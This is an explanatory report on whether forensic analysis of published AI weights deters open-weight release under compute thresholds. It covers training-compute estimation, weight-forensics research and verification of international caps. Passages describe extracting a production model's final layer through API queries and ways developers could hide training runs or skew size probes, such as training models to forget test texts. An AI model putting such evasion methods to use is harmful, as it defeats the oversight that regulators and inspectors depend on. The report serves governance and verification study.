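# Whether forensic scrutiny discourages open-weight release of frontier AI models

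## What does forensic scrutiny of model weights mean, and why might it affect what gets published?

Weight forensics is the practice of studying an artificial intelligence (AI) model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to work out how its developer built it. An investigator might want to know how large the model is, how much computing went into it, what data it learned from, or whether it was derived from another developer's model. When a developer publishes weights for anyone to download, a rival company, a university lab or a foreign intelligence service can test them however and for as long as it likes. A developer who expects such tests might prefer not to publish them.

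### Weights, tokens and training compute

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, mostly multiplication by large tables of numbers. The entries in those tables are the weights, also called parameters, and the largest models have trillions of them. Many recent large models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which only a few blocks of the model process each token, so the parameters used for each token (the "active parameters") are far fewer than the total.

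Training sets a model's weights. A program shows the model some data, measures its errors, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The long initial run over a huge body of text is called pre-training, and later runs that adapt the model to particular uses are called post-training. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing that total with a chip's speed. Their example is Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 53,000 A100s for a week, and more in practice because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

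One family of methods for studying a model from its weights alone examines the spectrum of each table of weights, a set of values that measure how strongly the table stretches its inputs in different directions. Before training, the spectrum looks like that of a random table. During training, a few large values separate from the rest, and in well-trained models the distribution often develops a long tail. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes WeightWatcher, an open-source tool that measures this tail layer by layer without needing the training data. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the shape of the tail as a fingerprint. This shape is largely set during pre-training and changes little in post-training, so it can link a modified model to its base model. Estimating compute requires a different calculation, based on the parameter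 count and the number of training tokens.

### Four ways to release a model

Open-weight release, the most open choice, means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download and run, usually without the training data. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish this from "open source", a label people often apply to such models even though the training data and training pipeline stay private. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, produced the framework jointly. It describes open-weight release as one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are public. It also lists outside scrutiny as a benefit of openness, since researchers can look for gaps between a developer's claims and a model's behaviour. The worry here is that this scrutiny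 might discourage developers from releasing weights.

A developer can also keep its large model (the teacher) private and publish a smaller one (the student) trained on the teacher's outputs, a process called distillation. Outsiders then have the student's weights but not the teacher's.

In an API-only service, customers' software sends queries through an application programming interface (API) to a model that stays on servers the developer controls or rents. Customers see the model's answers but not its weights, and the developer can monitor use, change the model or switch it off.

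Last, a developer can use a model itself without offering it to anyone outside. Laws can still apply to such an internal-only model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

A company may run its strongest model internally, sell access to the next strongest and publish the weights of a third. The risk of detection could therefore change which model it publishes without ending its open releases.

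### Why the law counts operations

Regulators want to identify the models most likely to be dangerous, preferably before anyone has built them. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available filter because it correlates with capability, a developer can estimate it before training, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it. They also call it an imperfect proxy for risk. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement imposes a duty or a ban, and they want regulators to use one mainly to decide which models to examine more closely.

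Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it is then classed as posing systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider may contest this presumption with evidence about what the model can do. The same guidelines treat a smaller variant of a general-purpose model as general-purpose too, so shrinking a model does not by itself take it outside the Act. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine which language models count as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, which also lists the 10^25 figure as under review.

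That figure quickly became outdated. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and that two exceeded 10^26. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update by April 2026.

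California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, covering models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed going further in November 2026, with baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and an emergency power to shut systems down. Chinese drafts have also mentioned training compute.

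Proposals for international agreements use far lower numbers, and use them as caps. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The draft agreement, for a coalition led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP but under the caps would need advance reporting, approved techniques and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while smaller runs would need no permission.

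| Rule | Line | What crossing it means | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | Law |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | Law; line under review |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Public transparency report; for firms with revenue over $500 million, also a published safety framework and reports on internal use | Law |
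| Draft agreement, monitored training | 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| Draft agreement, post-training | 10^23 FLOP | Ban | Proposal |
| Draft agreement, any training run | 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Proposal |

No international agreement limiting AI training is in force. Scher and colleagues themselves write that the political will for theirs does not yet exist.

Scher and colleagues' thresholds would still cover models that people already have on their own computers. They estimate that training took 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. Their draft restricts further training of such models but doesn't try to recall them, because they think it infeasible to stop people using weights that are already public.

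In Europe and California, crossing the compute threshold is lawful but triggers duties, so evidence of high training compute shows wrongdoing only if the developer failed to meet them. The draft agreement bans crossing its threshold, so the same evidence would itself show a breach. The agreement also directs the parties to assume that unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Possible responses range from diplomacy and economic sanctions to disrupting the project.

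### The hypothesis

Suppose a firm or state has accepted a rule on training and is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing them gives every other party permanent evidence about how the developer trained the model. The hypothesis is that this evidence makes others more likely to find a violation, or to wrongly believe they have found one, and that some developers will therefore withhold the model, serve it only through an API, or publish a smaller distilled model instead.

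Forensic scrutiny gives a developer a reason to withhold weights only to the extent that publishing them makes a violation more likely to be discovered. This increase is the added detection risk. Suppose inspectors would have a 60% chance of catching a secret training run through power consumption, chip records and whistleblowers, and a 65% chance if they also had the weights. The added detection risk is then five percentage points. A developer who expects to be caught anyway gains little by withholding the weights.

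The risk is hard to estimate in advance because releasing weights is permanent. Weights published today will still be available to investigators with better methods in five years, and the developer cannot withdraw them if one of those methods works.

If forensic methods produce false alarms, even a developer that complies with the compute cap has a reason to keep its weights private. A team that discovers a more efficient way to train may stay well under the cap and still produce a model that looks too capable for the compute it declared. A suspicious government could take that gap as proof of a hidden training run. To prove otherwise, the team might have to open its logs, data and code to a rival.

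Inspectors would want published weights because their other tools have gaps. Verification means checking whether parties are keeping to an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides this into confirming that declared uses of computing comply with the rules and confirming that no undeclared uses exist. Ruling out undeclared uses is difficult because better algorithms let smaller clusters do more and a developer can spread one training run over many sites, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

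*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that inspectors match every publicly available model to a declared training run. If all of them match, none came from an unverified run, and the paper infers that a significant unverified run is unlikely to have happened. That inference holds only if developers tend to release the models they train in secret. If fear of the check leads violators to keep those models private, every public model will match a declared run, however many secret runs there have been.

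### Three effects that are easy to confuse

Forensic scrutiny could deter developers from violating a treaty's cap in the first place. A developer who wants the commercial benefits of an open release and knows that outsiders will examine the weights may decide to stay under the cap, which is what the treaty's designers would want.

Forensic scrutiny could instead deter publication. A developer could train the oversized model anyway and keep it on its own servers. The public would then have no access to the weights, and inspectors would lose a source of evidence about the training run they most want to find.

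Forensic scrutiny could deter developers from training models above a compute threshold, or only from publishing them. Outside observers might see the same thing in both cases, because all the published models would fall below the threshold. For example, if several open-weight models were trained with about 9 × 10^23 FLOP under a 10^24 FLOP cap, their developers might be respecting the cap or keeping larger models private. Distinguishing the two requires evidence beyond the published weights.

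Scrutiny could also lead developers to disclose less while still publishing their weights. Developers often release a technical report with the weights, and training compute is much easier to estimate if the report gives the number of training tokens or the hours of chip time. A developer worried about scrutiny can publish the same weights with a less detailed report. Outsiders would then lose some of the most useful information, but a count of open-weight releases would not show the loss. This is also the cheapest of the three responses, because the developer keeps most of the commercial value of the release.

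### Why direct evidence is scarce

Direct evidence that forensic scrutiny discourages release would be a case in which a developer broke an agreement on training and then withheld the weights for fear of discovery. No such case can exist yet because no agreement is in force. Existing compute thresholds are a weak substitute, since they require paperwork for large models and developers report their own compute.

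A developer that withheld a model to avoid forensic scrutiny would be unlikely to admit it, because the admission would invite investigation. It could instead cite the danger of misuse or the wish to charge for access, and these reasons might well be true, though incomplete. Kumar and Manning raise a further possibility, that regulation could make it less attractive to release models above a threshold. It would then be hard to tell whether a company had withheld a model to avoid compliance costs or to hide something.

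Public data are little help because they mostly cover released models. To forecast how many models would pass each threshold, Kumar and Manning had to assume that 40% of the world's AI computing goes into training models for public release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Their count excludes models that developers withheld.

The remaining evidence comes from related disputes. Outsiders have examined published weights and accused developers of copying, American officials have accused Chinese companies of misusing chips and distilling American models, and export rules have treated open and closed weights differently. Developers in these cases faced embarrassment, lost business or legal trouble, and their later decisions to publish or withhold weights are on record. None faced the penalties proposed in the draft agreement.

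## What do published weights reveal about how a model was trained?

Anyone who downloads a published model can determine its size and design. Compute thresholds depend on how much training the model received, which is much harder to determine.

### What an examiner can read directly

A release normally includes the tables of weights, a configuration file that describes how they fit together, and the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. One large recent example is Qwen3.8-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba launched in August 2026. Alibaba's model team, Qwen, published the underlying model's weights as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The model card, a description published with the weights, lists 2.4 trillion total parameters, 95 billion active parameters and 92 layers. Each layer has 512 expert blocks, of which the model uses ten for each token, and one shared expert that it always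 uses.

An examiner can check these figures by counting weights. If each expert has the usual three tables of 8,192 by 2,048 numbers, it holds about 50 million weights, and 512 experts in each of 92 layers hold about 2.37 trillion. The eleven experts in use per layer account for about 51 billion of the active parameters. Most of the other active parameters are in the parts of the model that carry information between tokens, which are always in use.

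The files also show how many bits store each weight. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax, uses an 8-bit format but keeps the tables that handle incoming and outgoing tokens in 16 bits. The developer may have used a different format in training.

The tokenizer gives some idea of which languages the developer planned for. When it has no token for a character, it breaks the character into bytes. In samples that Zhang and colleagues ran through the Qwen3.8 tokenizer, these fragments made up 0.003% of the tokens in Russian text and 45% in Amharic.

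This evidence covers only the published model. Alibaba's paid service adds image input and other features that the open, text-only version lacks, and any extra training for those features may not show up in the public files.

### From parameters to compute

To get from a model's size to its training compute, researchers use a rule from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

C ≈ 6 × N × D

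Training compute can be estimated with the rule C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, for a total of six. For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the rule this way.

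Training Qwen3.8-Max, which has 95 billion active parameters, takes about 6 × 95 × 10^9 = 5.7 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Dividing a compute threshold by that figure gives the number of training tokens at which the model would cross the threshold. The model card gives no token count, but Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3-Max, an earlier model with over a trillion parameters, was pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens. The table includes that number for comparison.

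| Training tokens | Training compute | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 trillion | 10^24 FLOP | Cap on any training run in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement |
| 17.5 trillion | 10^25 FLOP | EU presumption of systemic risk |
| 36 trillion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Qwen3.8-Max, if Alibaba used as many tokens as for Qwen3-Max |
| 175 trillion | 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 |

Published weights reveal a model's exact parameter count but do not establish the number of training tokens. *UberWeb* estimates that training Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, while training a Llama model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10^23. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would prohibit the first training run and allow the second, but an examiner who only counted parameters could not tell them apart.

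How much this gap matters depends on the threshold. To stay under 10^24 FLOP, Alibaba would have had to train its 2.4-trillion-parameter model on fewer than 1.75 trillion tokens, though it trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion. An inspector would have good reason to doubt so low a figure even without further forensics. Crossing 10^26 FLOP would have taken nearly five times the tokens reported for Qwen3-Max, which is possible, but an inspector would need other evidence to show it. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls in between, and plausible values of D could put the model on either side of it. A strict cap therefore makes publishing a very large model risky however good or bad weight forensics is, while a small model with a very long training run would attract less suspicion.

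The rule also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text a model handles at once. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* treats this computation as minor for texts shorter than about twelve times the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers the model keeps for each token. Qwen3.8's width is 8,192, so the rule works up to about 98,000 tokens, but the model can take in 262,144. Training on very long documents would take more computation than the rule suggests, although three-quarters of the layers use a method that needs less computation for long texts.

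### Training that the formula misses

Even if D, the number of training tokens, were known, 6ND would not cover all the compute a developer used. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, calls its 6ND figures estimates and leaves reinforcement learning out of the total for its own model.

Reinforcement learning is a kind of post-training in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating an attempt uses only the prediction step, so it takes about 2N operations per token instead of 6N. A developer may generate many more attempts than the model learns from, and using a model to score them takes additional computation. The finished weights don't record the number of attempts or the computation used to generate and score them. Zhang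 and colleagues also point out that the weights reflect pre-training and post-training together and that an examiner cannot separate the two.

A developer may train the same design several times with different data or settings and publish the best result, in which case 6ND covers only the run that produced it. Sometimes the published model is an average of several runs. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) describes how the developers of the larger OLMo 2 models ran the last phase of training on several data mixtures and averaged the resulting weights. The averaged model has the same number of parameters as each version that went into it.

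Discarded runs, such as failed attempts and trial versions, leave no trace in the published weights. Whether they should count toward a compute threshold depends on the rule. EU guidelines count compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning as well as pre-training, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement bans any single run above its cap, so a developer could break it with a run whose results it later discarded.

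Estimating compute from hardware can catch such runs. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* presents hardware-based estimates as the main alternative to parameter-based ones. An inspector multiplies the number of chips by their working speed and the time they ran, none of which is recorded in the weights.

### Looking for the amount of training in the weights

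Several groups have looked for traces of D in the weights themselves. One idea uses quantization, which means rounding the weights to fewer bits and usually makes a model slightly worse. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) proposed the size of that damage as a measure of how much training a model had received. The researchers quantized saved versions of the Pythia models, which have between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, at points from 1 billion to 206 billion training tokens. From more than 1,500 quantized versions they fitted this equation:

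damage ≈ 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

The damage is the increase in prediction error, and P is the number of bits per weight after rounding. An examiner knows N, chooses P and measures the damage, and can in principle solve the equation for D, the token count. But if the damage figure is twice the true value, the resulting token count will be nearly four times too high.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found a more basic problem. The damage depends heavily on how developers lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights and is usually reduced towards the end of training. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage stayed roughly level over trillions of tokens, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell. The researchers also trained 160-million-parameter models on between about 10 billion and 100 billion tokens, and the final damage was similar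 in all of them. When they instead lowered the learning rate gradually throughout training, the damage did vary with the token count, so the measure may still carry some information. To use it, an examiner would have to know the learning-rate schedule and allow for post-training, which also changed the damage.

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues used a different method, based on the table in which a model stores a row of numbers for each token. Training changes a row when its token appears in the data, and the rows for common tokens tend to grow longer when treated as vectors. Qwen's table also has 243 spare rows that correspond to no token, which show what an untrained row looks like. The researchers estimated from public text how common ordinary tokens are and related this to the length of their rows. They then used the relationship to infer how often certain single-byte tokens had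 appeared in the training data.

They then compared the answers with direct estimates from the same public text. The two sets of estimates agreed to within a factor of four for Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model in the same family as Qwen3.8-Max, and to within about 12% for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. For Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM5-2B, the estimates from the weights were 50 to 60 times too low, because in those models the rows of very common tokens become shorter again. The method was much better at showing that a token had never appeared. In all four models it identified the same 13 byte values, exactly those that valid text cannot contain.

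Even an accurate result would give only a token's share of the training text, which doesn't reveal how many tokens the model was trained on. To convert shares into counts for Qwen3.8, Zhang and colleagues had to use the total reported for Qwen3, 36 trillion tokens.

Researchers have estimated the size of a training set directly, but only for very small sets. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 2,000 copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion on known numbers of pictures. They used some copies as references and matched the others to them by the spectra of their weight changes. The average error was 0.36 images for sets of one to six images, and about 6% for sets of up to 1,000, although the larger test had only five possible sizes to choose from. The method needs reference models trained from the same starting point in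 a similar way, and for a frontier language model each reference could cost as much as the model under investigation.

Most other successes involve tiny networks. *Classifying the classifier* (2020) showed that a small fraction of a network's weights can reveal which optimizer (the procedure for adjusting weights) was used to train it. The collections of trained networks that *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) lists for this kind of research consist mostly of small models trained on small standard datasets.

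In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude correctly inferred that one network had been trained for about three updates; Ahmed had stopped it after three. Claude based this on running averages that large language models generally don't store. It often misidentified the training data.

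### Recovering the training data

An examiner who could identify all of a model's training data could count it. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) attempted to identify fine-tuning data, a limited version of this task. They subtracted the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it to get the direction in which training had moved them. For each document in a public collection, they calculated how training on it would move the weights. Their algorithm, SELECT, then assembled a set of documents that together would move the weights in the same direction as the real change.

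To test the selection, the researchers trained a model on the chosen documents and compared it with one trained on the real data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) on 10,000 examples to sort news articles into four topics. A model trained on 1,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia passages reached 65% accuracy, while one trained on 1,000 passages chosen by SELECT reached 80% and one trained on the real data reached 88%. On a harder task with fourteen categories, SELECT raised accuracy from 40% to 60%, compared with 88% from real data.

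A second experiment used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and general web text. It measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 3.3 with random selection, 2.3 with SELECT and 2.0 with the real data.

SELECT finds documents with a similar training effect to the developer's data, but not necessarily the same documents. In the Llama experiment, the documents it selected were barely more similar to the real data than random ones, by the researchers' own measures. It did better when they mixed some of the real data into the collection, so it might help locate training text that is already public.

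Another weakness of the method for measuring compute is that Morris and colleagues assume the examiner already knows the number of training steps, which is close to what a compute inspector would want to find out. The method also needs the weights from before fine-tuning, but the Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B repository contains the post-trained model.

Weights can also give a rough idea of the kinds of text in the training data. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) analysed the table that models use to score possible next tokens, looking for groups of tokens that it treats alike. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the tightest groups consisted of English words spelled with the long s, a letter that printers used before the nineteenth century. Miyashita concluded that Google had trained the model on a large volume of digitised historical documents, but could not check this against Google's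 data. The result also gives no estimate of how many tokens the documents contained.

### Why the missing error rate matters

None of this research gives an error rate for estimating a large language model's total training tokens or training compute from the weights alone. The added detection risk, and therefore the hypothesis, depends on that error rate.

If a future method could estimate training compute to within a factor of four, a run at a legal cap of 10^24 FLOP could produce an estimate as high as 4 × 10^24. To avoid false accusations, inspectors would have to ignore estimates up to that level, and they would be certain to catch only runs above 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, sixteen times the cap. If they acted on lower estimates, they would catch more violations but also accuse some compliant developers.

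For now, people who estimate training compute rely largely on what developers write. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of training emissions, combined information on the structure of models on the sharing site Hugging Face with details from their model cards, documentation and papers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how that research group compiles its database of models, notes that sources often don't report training compute straightforwardly.

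Weights are stronger evidence when an inspector can compare them with other records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes re-running part of a training run and checking whether a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the resulting weights matches that of the model in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that developers declare their training data, code and intermediate results as well as the weights. If a developer claims that a particular run produced a public model, inspectors can use the published weights as a fixed result to test the claim against.

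Weights on their own are better suited to questions about a model's origin, and several disputes over copied models have turned on comparing them.

### Why the evidence lasts

Copies of a published model spread quickly. On 3 August 2026, Alibaba announced that it would release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). By 27 August, NVIDIA (2026) had posted its own quantized version on Hugging Face. Red Hat AI has also published a quantized version, *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4-FP8*. If Alibaba deleted its own files, these versions and any private downloads would remain. Quantization rounds the weights and loses fine detail, so an investigator would prefer a copy of the original, but a quantized version still preserves the architecture and parameter count.

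Testing old models with new methods can require few resources. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) checked 291 public repositories by fetching only the tables it needed. Zhang and colleagues also read just the 4.9 gigabytes they needed of MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, without downloading the whole model. The Gemma and Qwen models that Miyashita examined in 2026 had been public since 2024.

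Better tools for reading weights may be on the way. Ahmed was responding to a report by Takehi and colleagues that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell from a small network's weights which game it had learned to play. A leak could help investigators even without better tools. If a former employee or a court case revealed how many tokens Alibaba used for Qwen3.8-Max, anyone could multiply that number by 5.7 × 10^11 and compare the result with a threshold. But no later method will recover a discarded run that contributed nothing to the published weights.

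## How much stays hidden behind an API, inside a company or in a smaller distilled model?

A developer that keeps its weights private still leaves evidence. Customers can study an API model's answers, and the chips that trained it draw power and cost money whether or not the developer publishes the weights. The hypothesis that forensic scrutiny discourages open-weight release depends on how much less outsiders can learn without the weights.

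### What customers can work out through an API

In early 2024, customers could still extract real weights from some commercial models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, targeted the final layer, which turns the model's internal list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the list is much shorter, so the scores can't vary freely. If the list has 2,048 entries, every set of scores beyond the first 2,048 is a combination of earlier ones. They sent many random prompts, collected the scores and counted how many sets were independent. That count gave them the length of the list, called the model's width, and the same data gave them the final layer, up to an unknown linear transformation.

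OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers boost tokens of their choice. By boosting four tokens at a time and comparing them with a fixed reference token, Carlini and colleagues could rebuild the full list of scores. They recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. Width is only a rough guide to parameter count, and they saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the final layer.

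OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. The paper suggests several defences, including adding noise to the scores and limiting use of the two features together. Another is to pad the final layer so that the model looks wider than it is. The researchers tried this on the small version of GPT-2 and made its width of 768 look like 1,024. An API provider can therefore close a leak after someone finds it, or make outsiders measure the model incorrectly, but neither is possible once the weights are public.

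Newer methods need only the text of the answers. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it remembers texts that nearly every language model has seen many times, since larger models remember more of them. It uses 37 such texts, including *Hamlet*, *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution. The tester gives the model fragments of 4 to 24 words and asks for the next word. With 100 fragments per text at each of six lengths, five wordings of the request, and four obscure texts added for comparison, the test takes 123,000 queries per model.

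The result is a profile of 444 accuracy figures, which a standard statistical method reduces to one score, z. Nikolić then fitted a curve to 19 open-weight models of known size, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters:

size in billions of parameters ≈ 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

All 19 are dense models, which use every parameter for every token. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the other 18, every prediction fell within a factor of two of the truth. Halving the estimate therefore gives a cautious lower bound. A second test compares the unknown model with models of known size across the texts, and uses the size of the largest one it beats as another lower bound. When this test ranked one dense model as larger than another, it was right about 90% of the time. The final figure is the higher of the two bounds.

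The method does much worse on mixture-of-experts models. Nikolić tested 16 open ones. The lower bound was correct for all of them, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, with a median of about 31%. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, the lower bound was only 111 billion.

For closed models, the lower bounds on parameter count included 433 billion for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 111 billion for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Outsiders can't check these, but Alibaba's models allow a partial comparison. The bound for its closed Qwen3.6-Max-Preview was 104 billion, while the earlier Qwen3-Max had over a trillion parameters and the later Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion. If Qwen3.6-Max-Preview was of similar size, about nine-tenths or more of its parameters stayed hidden behind the API.

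A rival method estimates a model's size from its knowledge of obscure facts, on the reasoning that a model has to store such facts and can't deduce them. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions and calibrated the scores on 93 open-weight models. The 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it. For one of OpenAI's Mini models, Nikolić reports a lower bound of 12 billion parameters, while Li's method gives an estimate of 137 billion. Both could be right, since Nikolić's figure is only a minimum, but a range that wide would be of little use to an inspector.

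Both methods also depend on other developers publishing models of known size to use for calibration. The largest dense model in Nikolić's set has 405 billion parameters, so the comparison test can't produce a higher bound than that. If developers stopped publishing large models, closed ones would become harder to measure.

### From a model's size to its compute

Even a good estimate of total size is a poor guide to training compute, because the 6ND formula uses active parameters. Suppose an inspector learns that a closed model has 405 billion parameters and guesses that its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. If the model is dense, training took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B uses only 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token. If the closed model activates the same share, training took about 1.6 × 10^24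 FLOP, well below the threshold. The inspector can't tell which figure is right from the model's answers alone, since, as Li found, factual knowledge tracks total parameters better than active ones.

A much lower cap makes the inspector's job easier, as it does with published weights. Both figures exceed the 10^24 FLOP cap in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. The sparser model would have stayed under that cap only if it had been trained on fewer than about 9.6 trillion tokens.

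A developer could also interfere with the measurement to hide its model's size. Nikolić assumes that providers don't do this, but acknowledges that one could lower its model's score by training the model to forget the texts. The test also requires switching off the model's reasoning, and Nikolić had to leave out Google's Gemini Pro because its API did not allow this. Li's method has a similar weakness, since a model that refuses to answer questions looks smaller than it is.

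APIs are worse at hiding how a model is related to others. Models that share weights or a training history tend to give the same wrong answers to obscure questions, and Li used this to distinguish sibling models, models with further training and models retrained from scratch, without access to their weights. A developer worried about being accused of copying would therefore gain less from an API than one worried about exposing its compute total.

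### Counting chips instead

Outsiders can also estimate training compute without any access to the model. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, gives a formula based on hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. As an illustration, take a cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. If they run for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 35% utilisation, the total is:

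20,000 × 7.8 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about five times the EU threshold and half of California's, and the calculation uses nothing about the model's design or data.

An outsider would probably know the number of chips better than the other inputs. According to a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, large training runs usually last two to four months, at 20% to 60% utilisation. For the same 20,000 chips, those ranges give between 2 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Training with 8-bit numbers could double the speed and push the top figure higher. This range is far wider than the 30% margin of error the Commission allows in developers' own estimates, but all of it is above the EU threshold.

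The Joint Research Centre study compared compute estimates from hardware with estimates from parameters and tokens for 23 models whose developers disclosed enough for both. The two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is close enough for chip records to substitute for weights in estimating how much compute a developer used.

Tying the chips to a particular run is difficult. A cluster's size and age show how much computing its owner could have done, but the owner may have spent the time serving customers or training several smaller models. To tell these apart, an inspector would need usage logs, or records from the cloud company that rented out the machines. A low cap makes this harder. At 35% utilisation, the illustrative cluster would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 40 hours, so the inspector would have to account for almost every two-day stretch of its use.

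Chip evidence is available however a developer releases its model, so publishing the weights adds less to the risk of detection when chip records are better.

### What remains when a model stays inside the company

A model used only inside a company produces no public answers to study. Outsiders have only chips, power use, staff and leaks as evidence, and they may not know the model exists.

The Joint Research Centre study lists several ways to find undeclared training runs. Regulators could keep a map of large clusters and their owners, require cloud companies to identify customers who rent a lot of computing, and protect employees who report violations. They could also use energy records to check a declared figure. Each method has gaps. A developer can split its work among several cloud companies, and if it owns its data centres, regulators have no independent supplier to ask. The study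 also estimates that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which is a further problem for European regulators.

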